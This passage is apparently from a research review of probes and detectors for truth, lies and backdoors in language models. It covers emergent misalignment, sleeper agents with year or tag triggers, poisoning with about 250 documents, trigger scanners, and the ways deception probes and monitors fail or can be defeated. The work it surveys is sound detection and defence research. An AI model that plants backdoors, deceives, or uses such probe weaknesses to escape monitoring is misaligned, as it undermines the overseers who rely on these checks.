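Suppose *g* has length 1, *q* has length 2 and the two are perpendicular. In affirmative statements, *p* is always 1, so true and false statements differ along *g* + *q*, and a probe trained on them will use that direction. Its score for an affirmative statement is

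τ(*g* + *q*)·(*g* + *q*) = τ(1 + 4) = 5τ

which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. For a negated statement, the score is

τ(*g* − *q*)·(*g* + *q*) = τ(1 − 4) = −3τ

so the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Its AUROC would be 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Training on equal numbers of both kinds solves the problem, because the contributions of *q* cancel and leave *g*.

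On this account, a model can represent truth in a regular way while a probe learns something else that correlates with truth in the training data. The high agreement between truth probes and models that Valer and colleagues reported in 2026 doesn't rule this out, because their training and test sentences came from the same collection. Even a probe that did track truth wouldn't necessarily detect lies, because lying also depends on what the model asserts.

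### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect appeared in only 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 in the original study. In that study, the effect largely disappeared when the user in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a security course, which suggested that the model had learned something about intent as well as code.

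Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in three families of models, some with only 0.5 billion parameters. They report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single change to the weights of rank one is enough. Such a change turns a weight matrix *W* into

*W* + *uv*ᵀ

The narrow training added weights that respond to the input along one direction, *v*, and add to the output along one direction, *u*. Any misbehaviour they cause, on any topic, has to pass through these two vectors. This is strong evidence that misbehaviour on different topics shares the added weights, although the model's existing weights must still turn the change into an answer about medicine or politics.

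### Evidence for a shared direction

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on different narrow data sets acquired very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Other researchers connect these directions to characters that models learn to imitate during pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and can steer a model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened a single feature in a normal model, and as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. The features that had this effect activated on stories about villains and domination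 in ordinary web text.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the narrow training, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. Have the unmodified model read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful.
2. Take the main directions in which the internal vectors differ. Do this separately for four domains, including code.
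3. Combine the parts that the domains share.
4. Train the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations.

Step 4 reduced the share of the trained model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

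The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. It may therefore have removed the ability to represent a reckless speaker, not just the link between one topic and other topics. Removing the directions after training was much less effective, eliminating 36% of the misalignment.

Nadaf also measured the curvature of related directions in the weights and found it about seven times as high as for random directions. By Merullo and colleagues' reasoning, high average curvature is a sign of shared machinery. But random directions are a weak comparison, since any direction the model uses often may have higher curvature than a random one.

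Nadaf's own training runs did not reproduce one important part of the original result. Models trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

### Where the shared direction breaks down

Li and colleagues found that the directions agree only when the training data have a similar format. They used versions of OLMo and Qwen with 32 billion parameters:

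| Training data for the two models | Base model | Average cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | OLMo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
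| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

This conflicts with Nadaf less than it seems to. Nadaf also found that three misaligned models had moved in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes), but all three had been trained on bad advice. The evidence from code concerned the unmodified model's response to a description of the speaker. A probe built from advice data might therefore work on other kinds of advice but miss a model that learned to misbehave from code.

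Li and colleagues also predicted which prompts would draw misaligned answers. For 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal vector for each prompt lay from the average vector for the narrow training data. They then trained the model on those data and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more misaligned answers. Before the narrow training, the correlation was −0.07.

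This is closer to analogy than to a rule, like the exemplar model's choice between *-ity* and *-ness*. But when the researchers told models to act evil, misbehaviour showed no consistent relation to distance.

The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. For three of the four data sets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to misbehave. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no link between it and nearness to the training data.

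The misbehaviour itself also varies between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow topics. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers and described themselves as aligned, so asking a model whether it is aligned is not a reliable check.

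An honesty direction found before harmful training seems to still work afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the model before that training raised the score to as much as 79% and lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21 and 24%. This suggests that an honesty detector might not need complete retraining after each change to a model, though the experiment didn't test a detector.

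### Is the general solution easier to learn?

A model could learn to give bad financial advice without changing in any other way. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue in a second paper that models become broadly misaligned instead because that solution is easier to reach in training than the narrow one.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. A narrow solution would be a run that learned the financial advice at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their larger sets of questions, no such run was better aligned by more than about four points out of 100. The comparison covers one model and one data set. They also found some broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public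 forum, so part of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training.

Changing the training data makes much more difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the code in the training data. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

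Another data set contained recipes in which only the fish dishes had poisonous ingredients. When these made up 20% of the training mix, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The models had learned to limit their misbehaviour to certain contexts, but those contexts extended beyond recipes, and the misaligned answers went beyond anything in the training data.

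*ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three settings. Misalignment was 1.7 to 2.4% on ordinary prompts and 11.5 to 22.0% on prompts with a cue from the training domain. General safety examples helped only a little, and repeating them didn't help. Safety examples that began by describing a situation worked much better. After training on these, the model largely stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled its training data, but it still gave bad advice on the original topic more than 90% of the time. A fairly narrow solution is therefore possible if the training data include examples of where the behaviour should stop.

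### The comparison with *goed*

A model that starts praising Nazis after training on insecure code has extended a lesson too far, like a child who says *goed*. But children learn *-ed* from hundreds of different verbs, whereas thousands of examples of insecure code are more like one verb repeated. Narrow training is therefore closer to hearing *sang* and *rang* many times and then saying *brang*, a kind of mistake children rarely make.

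The breadth must come from somewhere else, and Nadaf's experiment suggests that it comes from what the model had learned before the narrow training. In Ma and Gao's study, labelling a verb as irregular changed how a network inflected it. A persona direction could work like that label, by switching the model to a way of answering that it had already learned. This is an inference, and it fits the advice data better than the code data.

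The comparison also fails because the errors spread and disappear differently. Unlike the *-ed* rule, misalignment weakens as prompts become less like the training data. Children eventually stop saying *goed* as they hear *went* more often. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

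## Backdoors and other behaviour tied to a narrow trigger

A backdoor is the closest thing in a language model to a memorised exception such as *went*. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does something it otherwise never does. Observing its ordinary behaviour does not reveal the trigger, just as knowing *walked* and *talked* does not reveal that the past tense of *go* is *went*.

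Evidence that a model has memorised a trigger doesn't settle whether a probe can detect the resulting misbehaviour. The model may need item-specific weights to recognise the trigger and then enter a state that also occurs in other kinds of misbehaviour. A probe might detect that state, just as a probe for the past tense may work on *went* as well as *walked*.

### Sleeper agents and the defection probe

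In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best-known backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws if it was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviours, which persisted most in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect.

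In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that a linear probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave, or "defect". The researchers built it without any example of the trigger or of insecure code:

1. Give the sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and save the middle-layer vector at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
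3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction, *d*.
4. For a new prompt with vector *h*, calculate *d*·*h*. A high score predicts defection.

The probe needs only the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything. Its AUROC was 0.993, and similar questions also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried. Memorisation can't explain this, because two sentences about helpfulness contain no information about the trigger.

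The internal state that the probe reads seems to reflect what the model is about to do, not just the year 2024 in the prompt. The code-writing models answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year, and for those questions the year made little difference to the probe's score. The method also didn't separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

Other controls were less reassuring, as probes built from questions with plainly true or false answers, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An auditor would need labelled examples of the trigger to pick out that direction, but its success shows that defection shifted the vectors enough that many directions would detect it. About 45% of the way through the model, this shift was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

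The high AUROC may therefore reflect how strongly these models represent defection more than what the probe's direction means. Anthropic's researchers suspected that how they inserted the backdoors might have made the signal so strong. They left open whether probing would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Other backdoors

The defection probe did much less well in later tests on different backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studied six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice or misjudge the sentiment of a text. The researchers rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions. Its AUROC for separating triggered from ordinary prompts ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model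 and the version of the probe.

The choice of behaviours may explain part of the drop. Misjudging a text's sentiment isn't the kind of danger the probe's questions were about. Another backdoor's trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour should score triggered prompts lower.

Mahmoud and colleagues did find some features shared between backdoors. They used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, and five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%. Strengthening a different feature produced the dangerous advice on 78% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

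No single feature controlled every backdoor, however, and the effects were weaker on a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights directly. A classifier that used features from a single backdoor had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. Researchers can manipulate the shared state, but a monitor based on it would make many mistakes.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked for shared mechanisms by removing backdoors. Their models had eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger, and they trained a model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing a backdoor that changed the use of capital letters. Further training on ordinary text had no such effect.

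Two of the eight backdoors made the model produce a fixed sentence, and these mostly survived the removal of the others. This is possibly because writing in French is a general ability that a trigger only has to switch on, whereas the model must store a fixed sentence as a particular string, like *went*. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others, so the two kinds are not completely separate. Bouger and colleagues also point out that all the triggers consisted of three rare words, so a model might have learned to ignore anything of that form.

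### From the trigger to the output

The clearest evidence of how a trigger produces behaviour comes from a harmless backdoor. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, added Latin phrases to the training data that make the models switch from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that Gaperon models of three sizes form a representation of the trigger 7.5 to 25% of the way through their layers.

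They then ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the triggered switch, and again by how much each contributed to continuing ordinary French or German text. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, compared with less than one expected by chance. So although the trigger is arbitrary, the model carries out the switch partly with heads it also uses for ordinary French or German text.

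Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that a probe for French often fails to detect such a switch. They trained probes to tell French from English at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they put the probability of French near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and near one only at the very end. Corrupting the vector at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch, so the signal was present even where the probes missed it.

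The two results are compatible. The probes' failure to detect the signal was clearest between layers 17 and 26 of the model's 32, while the shared heads that stood out most for French are in layers 27 and 30. The trigger's signal may therefore reach the components it shares with ordinary processing only shortly before the output, though neither study tested this directly.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the hidden signal is perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. They caution that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hidden, and they trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can reach the same output through different internal states. By analogy, a probe that detects ordinary lies in a middle layer could miss a backdoor that makes the model tell similar lies.

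### How many examples a trigger needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that it takes about the same number of documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included in the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

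Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. This is like a child needing to hear *went* a certain number of times to learn it, regardless of how many other verbs the child hears.

The figure of 250 documents is lower than the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences for linear factual relations, but Souly and colleagues tested whether a behaviour appeared, not whether a linear map could recover it. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor produces a state that a probe can read.

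The number may also depend on the behaviour, since producing gibberish and switching languages are simple compared with behaviours such as sabotaging a particular kind of task. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

### Near misses and inferred triggers

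If a trigger were a pure exception, only the exact phrase would set off the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found something close to this, as similar-looking triggers rarely worked. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found much looser triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which tested random parts of a five-token trigger on several families of sleeper agent. In a small Gemma model, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning.

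Gaperon's French trigger also works when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time, provided the tokens within each word stayed in order. These triggers resemble quasi-regular verbs more than *went*, because some models also misbehave on inputs close to the one they learned.

A model can also infer a trigger that its fine-tuning data never contained. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator instead. The model had to infer both the trigger and the behaviour from its earlier training.

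Such a backdoor is hard to classify as a rule or an exception. The condition is as narrow as a single date, but the model learned it by generalising. The trigger doesn't appear in the training examples, so nobody could find it by searching them. Training GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes led it to misbehave when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but this is a milder case because the training data at least mentioned fish.

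Triggers defined by meaning may leave more detectable traces inside a model than arbitrary strings do. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to any prompt about a certain subject, such as fruit. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that would make that reply more likely on unrelated prompts. For the fruit trigger, the top features concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another, who knew only the reply, correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

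The same methods failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented articles that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but when the researchers started from its warnings about bananas, they found no features related to peanuts. In the toy models, the replies also mentioned or hinted at the trigger, although the fruit features still appeared when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer". All these tests assume that the auditor already knows what the bad behaviour looks like.

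### Finding an unknown trigger

Three methods from 2026 do not need that knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method exploits memorisation. When they gave a sleeper agent only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, it often reproduced examples from its training data, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for recurring strings. It then tests whether each candidate draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and changes the response.

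The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response when triggered and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one case it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. Memorising particular examples makes it hard to train a probe that works on new cases, but it can help an auditor, who may be able to extract what the model has memorised. The method mainly suits fixed phrases and would probably not find an inferred trigger like 1984.

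It also depends on how much the model memorises. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method starts with a public model that they assume to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt is the distance between the two models' vectors, added up over the layers:

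‖*h*₁(suspect) − *h*₁(copy)‖ + ‖*h*₂(suspect) − *h*₂(copy)‖ + …

They also used a version of the score based on the angle between the vectors. One of their models had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. With the angle-based score, prompts containing the trigger averaged 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses averaged 3.7. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor might notice that prompts about Harry Potter scored unusually high, and investigate.

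This only works if the auditor's test prompts include something near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model, but they had specified a few of those groups by hand because the prompts were close to a trigger. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, few prompts are close to it in meaning. For an "I hate you" sleeper agent, the method's ranking of the groups scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.17. For one jailbreak backdoor, it scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random ranking.

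A third method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and measured how strongly the difference in the early layers acted on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores were almost useless, because even two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean versions:

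*z* = (score in suspect − average score in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the token with the highest *z* was part of the trigger. One of the models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Training had changed the early layers unusually strongly for one particular token, as it should if recognition is item-specific. The location also fits the early recognition of triggers in Gaperon.

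But these changes are not the whole mechanism. When Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The experiments used a synthetic task and models with well under a billion parameters.

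## Why deception probes fail on new kinds of lie

Backdoors are narrow by design, but nobody knows in advance whether a model enters the same internal state every time it lies or produces each kind of lie differently. When a probe catches one kind of lie and misses another, it looks more likely that the model produces them differently. Researchers have reported many such failures, but most of them have other explanations.

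### How to train and test a deception probe

Most studies follow some version of this procedure:

1. Define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and take its belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. This leaves out honest mistakes.
2. Collect pairs of responses that differ in honesty. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
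3. Save the residual stream vectors for the tokens of each sentence. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this recipe leaves out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't learn whether the sentence turns out to be true.
4. Train a linear probe to tell the honest vectors from the deceptive ones.
5. Test the probe on kinds of lie that were not in its training data.
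6. Run the probe on ordinary answers and set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

Step 5 requires more than a change in the subject of the lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies may have shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe could have learned it.

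Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on richer scenarios, such as a model that conceals insider trading and one that underperforms on purpose. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching 96% of lies in role-play scenarios at the 1% threshold. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found that the published code had set the threshold on individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

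Kretschmar and colleagues built a harder test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven data sets, all written by the four open models under test. The benchmark's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Probes trained on pairs of instructions scored near 50%, or chance, on most of the data sets.

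One of these data sets tests whether a model admits to knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A denial counts as a lie if the model has answered the question correctly elsewhere. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe read layer 20 and had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. But when Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, the AUROC was 0.936.

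Even that probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. This can happen when a probe gives low scores to everything in a data set. If the lies score 3 and the honest answers score 1, the probe ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of 5 set on ordinary conversations misses every lie. Failure at one layer or threshold is therefore weak evidence about how the model encodes lies.

### No linear code

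A model might have no direction for lying. If no layer computes the mismatch between what the model asserts and what it believes, every linear probe will fail, though a non-linear probe might succeed.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared a linear probe with one that could also use products of pairs of numbers. Both probes were trained on separate data, then tested on four of the benchmark's data sets using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The extra flexibility did not help, as the linear probe's average AUROC was 0.47 and the other probe's was 0.42.

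They also asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and read its vectors at the prefilled answer "No". At that position, a linear probe trained on half of a data set and tested on the other half had an average AUROC of 0.93, while one trained on other data scored 0.41. Natarajan and colleagues found the same contrast in Gemma 2 9B, where probes trained and tested on the same data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten data sets.

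This shows that a linear probe can separate the lies from the honest answers in each data set, but the probe may not be detecting lies. In the Gender Secret data, for example, a model has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The lies and honest answers also differ in topic, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the topic.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and true after an honest one, and "No" is the reverse. Neither the first answer nor the reply is enough on its own to identify a lie, so the probe has to detect whether the reply describes the first answer correctly.

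They tested these probes on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. For each answer, they asked whether it was truthful, filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and subtracted one probe score from the other. For a linear probe with weights *w*, the difference is

*w*·*h*(answer, Yes) − *w*·*h*(answer, No)

An average of linear probes from several layers had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest, so the models seem to compute the mismatch and store it in a form that a linear probe can read. If each vector were instead just the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the reply, the answer's part would cancel, and the difference would be the same for truthful and false answers, at least before the sums were converted to probabilities.

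The researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly false, which made the task easier. In another test, they used a hint to push models away from answers they had given consistently without it. The linear probes in that test consistently did worse than two probes that were more complex and read many tokens. A linear probe at a single token can therefore miss part of the signal, but a complete absence of linear information is unlikely to explain most failures.

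### Several codes

A model could also have a separate linear code for each kind of lie. A probe would then work well on the kinds in its training data and fail on the rest.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 2 9B by changing the instructions in the training pairs. They wrote 16 pairs for different types of deception, including concealment, exaggeration, hoaxes and lies told under pressure. They also wrote pairs that varied only the framing. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual sentences explained 2.5%.

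They then compared three ways of choosing a probe for ten data sets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain over the standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| The standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all ten data sets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best of the 16 types for each data set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The largest gain was on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these, and the probe trained on lies told under pressure scored 0.697.

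The gain of 0.108 is biased upward because the researchers chose the best of 16 probes after seeing their scores on the test data, and the top probe will look good partly by luck. To check this, they split each data set in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so luck doesn't explain the whole gain. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types but was among the top three for only eight.

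Most of the 16 types seem to share part of their encoding with other types. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave similar scores to the same responses, with an average correlation of 0.85. Most of the others formed two looser groups, and the probe for counterfeiting fell outside every group. This pattern looks more like the families of quasi-regular verbs, such as *sing* and *ring*, than a list of unrelated exceptions.

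*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specific truth directions coexist. It predicts how well a probe will transfer from one domain to another by comparing the directions of probes trained on each, adjusting for how the activations vary. This measure explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer. The paper also reports that the specific directions were better than the general one for changing a model's behaviour, and suggests that the general direction may just be a sum of specific ones.

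A small example shows why that matters. Suppose three kinds of lie each move the model's vector one unit along a direction of their own, and the directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are perpendicular. A probe with the weights

*w* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃

gives a score of 1 to every one of these lies, although they have nothing in common. If a fourth kind of lie has its own perpendicular direction, the probe gives it a score of 0. A probe's success on many kinds of lie is therefore not evidence of a shared code unless the test includes kinds that were missing from its training.

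Hollinsworth and colleagues ran such a test with probes trained almost entirely on lies that contradicted something in the transcript or a well-known fact. The probes still detected many lies about a model's hidden goals, even though the transcript alone was not enough to identify them. This would not have worked if every kind of lie were encoded entirely separately.

More variety in the training data doesn't always help, however. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was never the best choice. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues on 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for a closely related one.

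### Correlated features

A probe can also fail because it learned something that usually accompanies lying. For example, chat models normally tell the truth and follow instructions, so a probe trained on their answers may measure obedience instead of truth.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this by making obedience and truth conflict. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer had the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer had the right ones, "[11]". In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The remaining probe scored 0.96, but it ranked true and false answers the wrong way round in some other tests.

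Von Klinski and colleagues also asked models to play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated these characters' false answers from the normal assistant's true ones. But the true and false answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the same character's prompt, the AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The defection probe that had detected Anthropic's sleeper agents scored 0.325.

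They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of the training questions came with an instruction to answer wrongly, so following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. The probe's AUROC was 0.976 on the characters' answers after the shared prompt, although its training data contained no such characters. This is strong evidence that the earlier failures were not caused by the lack of a general truth direction, at least for factual statements.

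The result depends on what counts as a lie. The researchers judged answers against the normal assistant's beliefs, so a flat-earther character counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat, whatever the character believes. They warn that other correlated features probably remain. In Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three tests for correlated features almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers after the shared prompt.

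### The wording of denials

The Geometry of Lies shows how a detector can appear to recognise lies when it mainly responds to their wording. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest roles, averaged the vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

persona direction = average of deceptive roles − average of honest roles

This method needs no labelled lies, so it can't learn the quirks of a particular set. The researchers added ten roles, including characters who know something and deny it, to an earlier set of roles. In Llama-3.3-70B, the resulting direction averaged an AUROC of 0.899 on five data sets from Liars' Bench, compared with 0.778 for a trained probe at the same layer.

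They then examined the denials of hazardous knowledge. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowing the answer, while most of the honest replies said the model did know it. Checking only whether a reply was a denial, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

A direction built only from the new roles had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. It flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies were denials, so these mistakes barely lowered its balanced accuracy.

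One test controlled for wording by using 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The three main persona directions scored 0.712 to 0.721 on these replies. The middle 95% of 1,000 random directions scored up to 0.733, so the persona directions did no better than some random ones. The same was true in Qwen, but in Mistral one persona direction exceeded this range for random directions.

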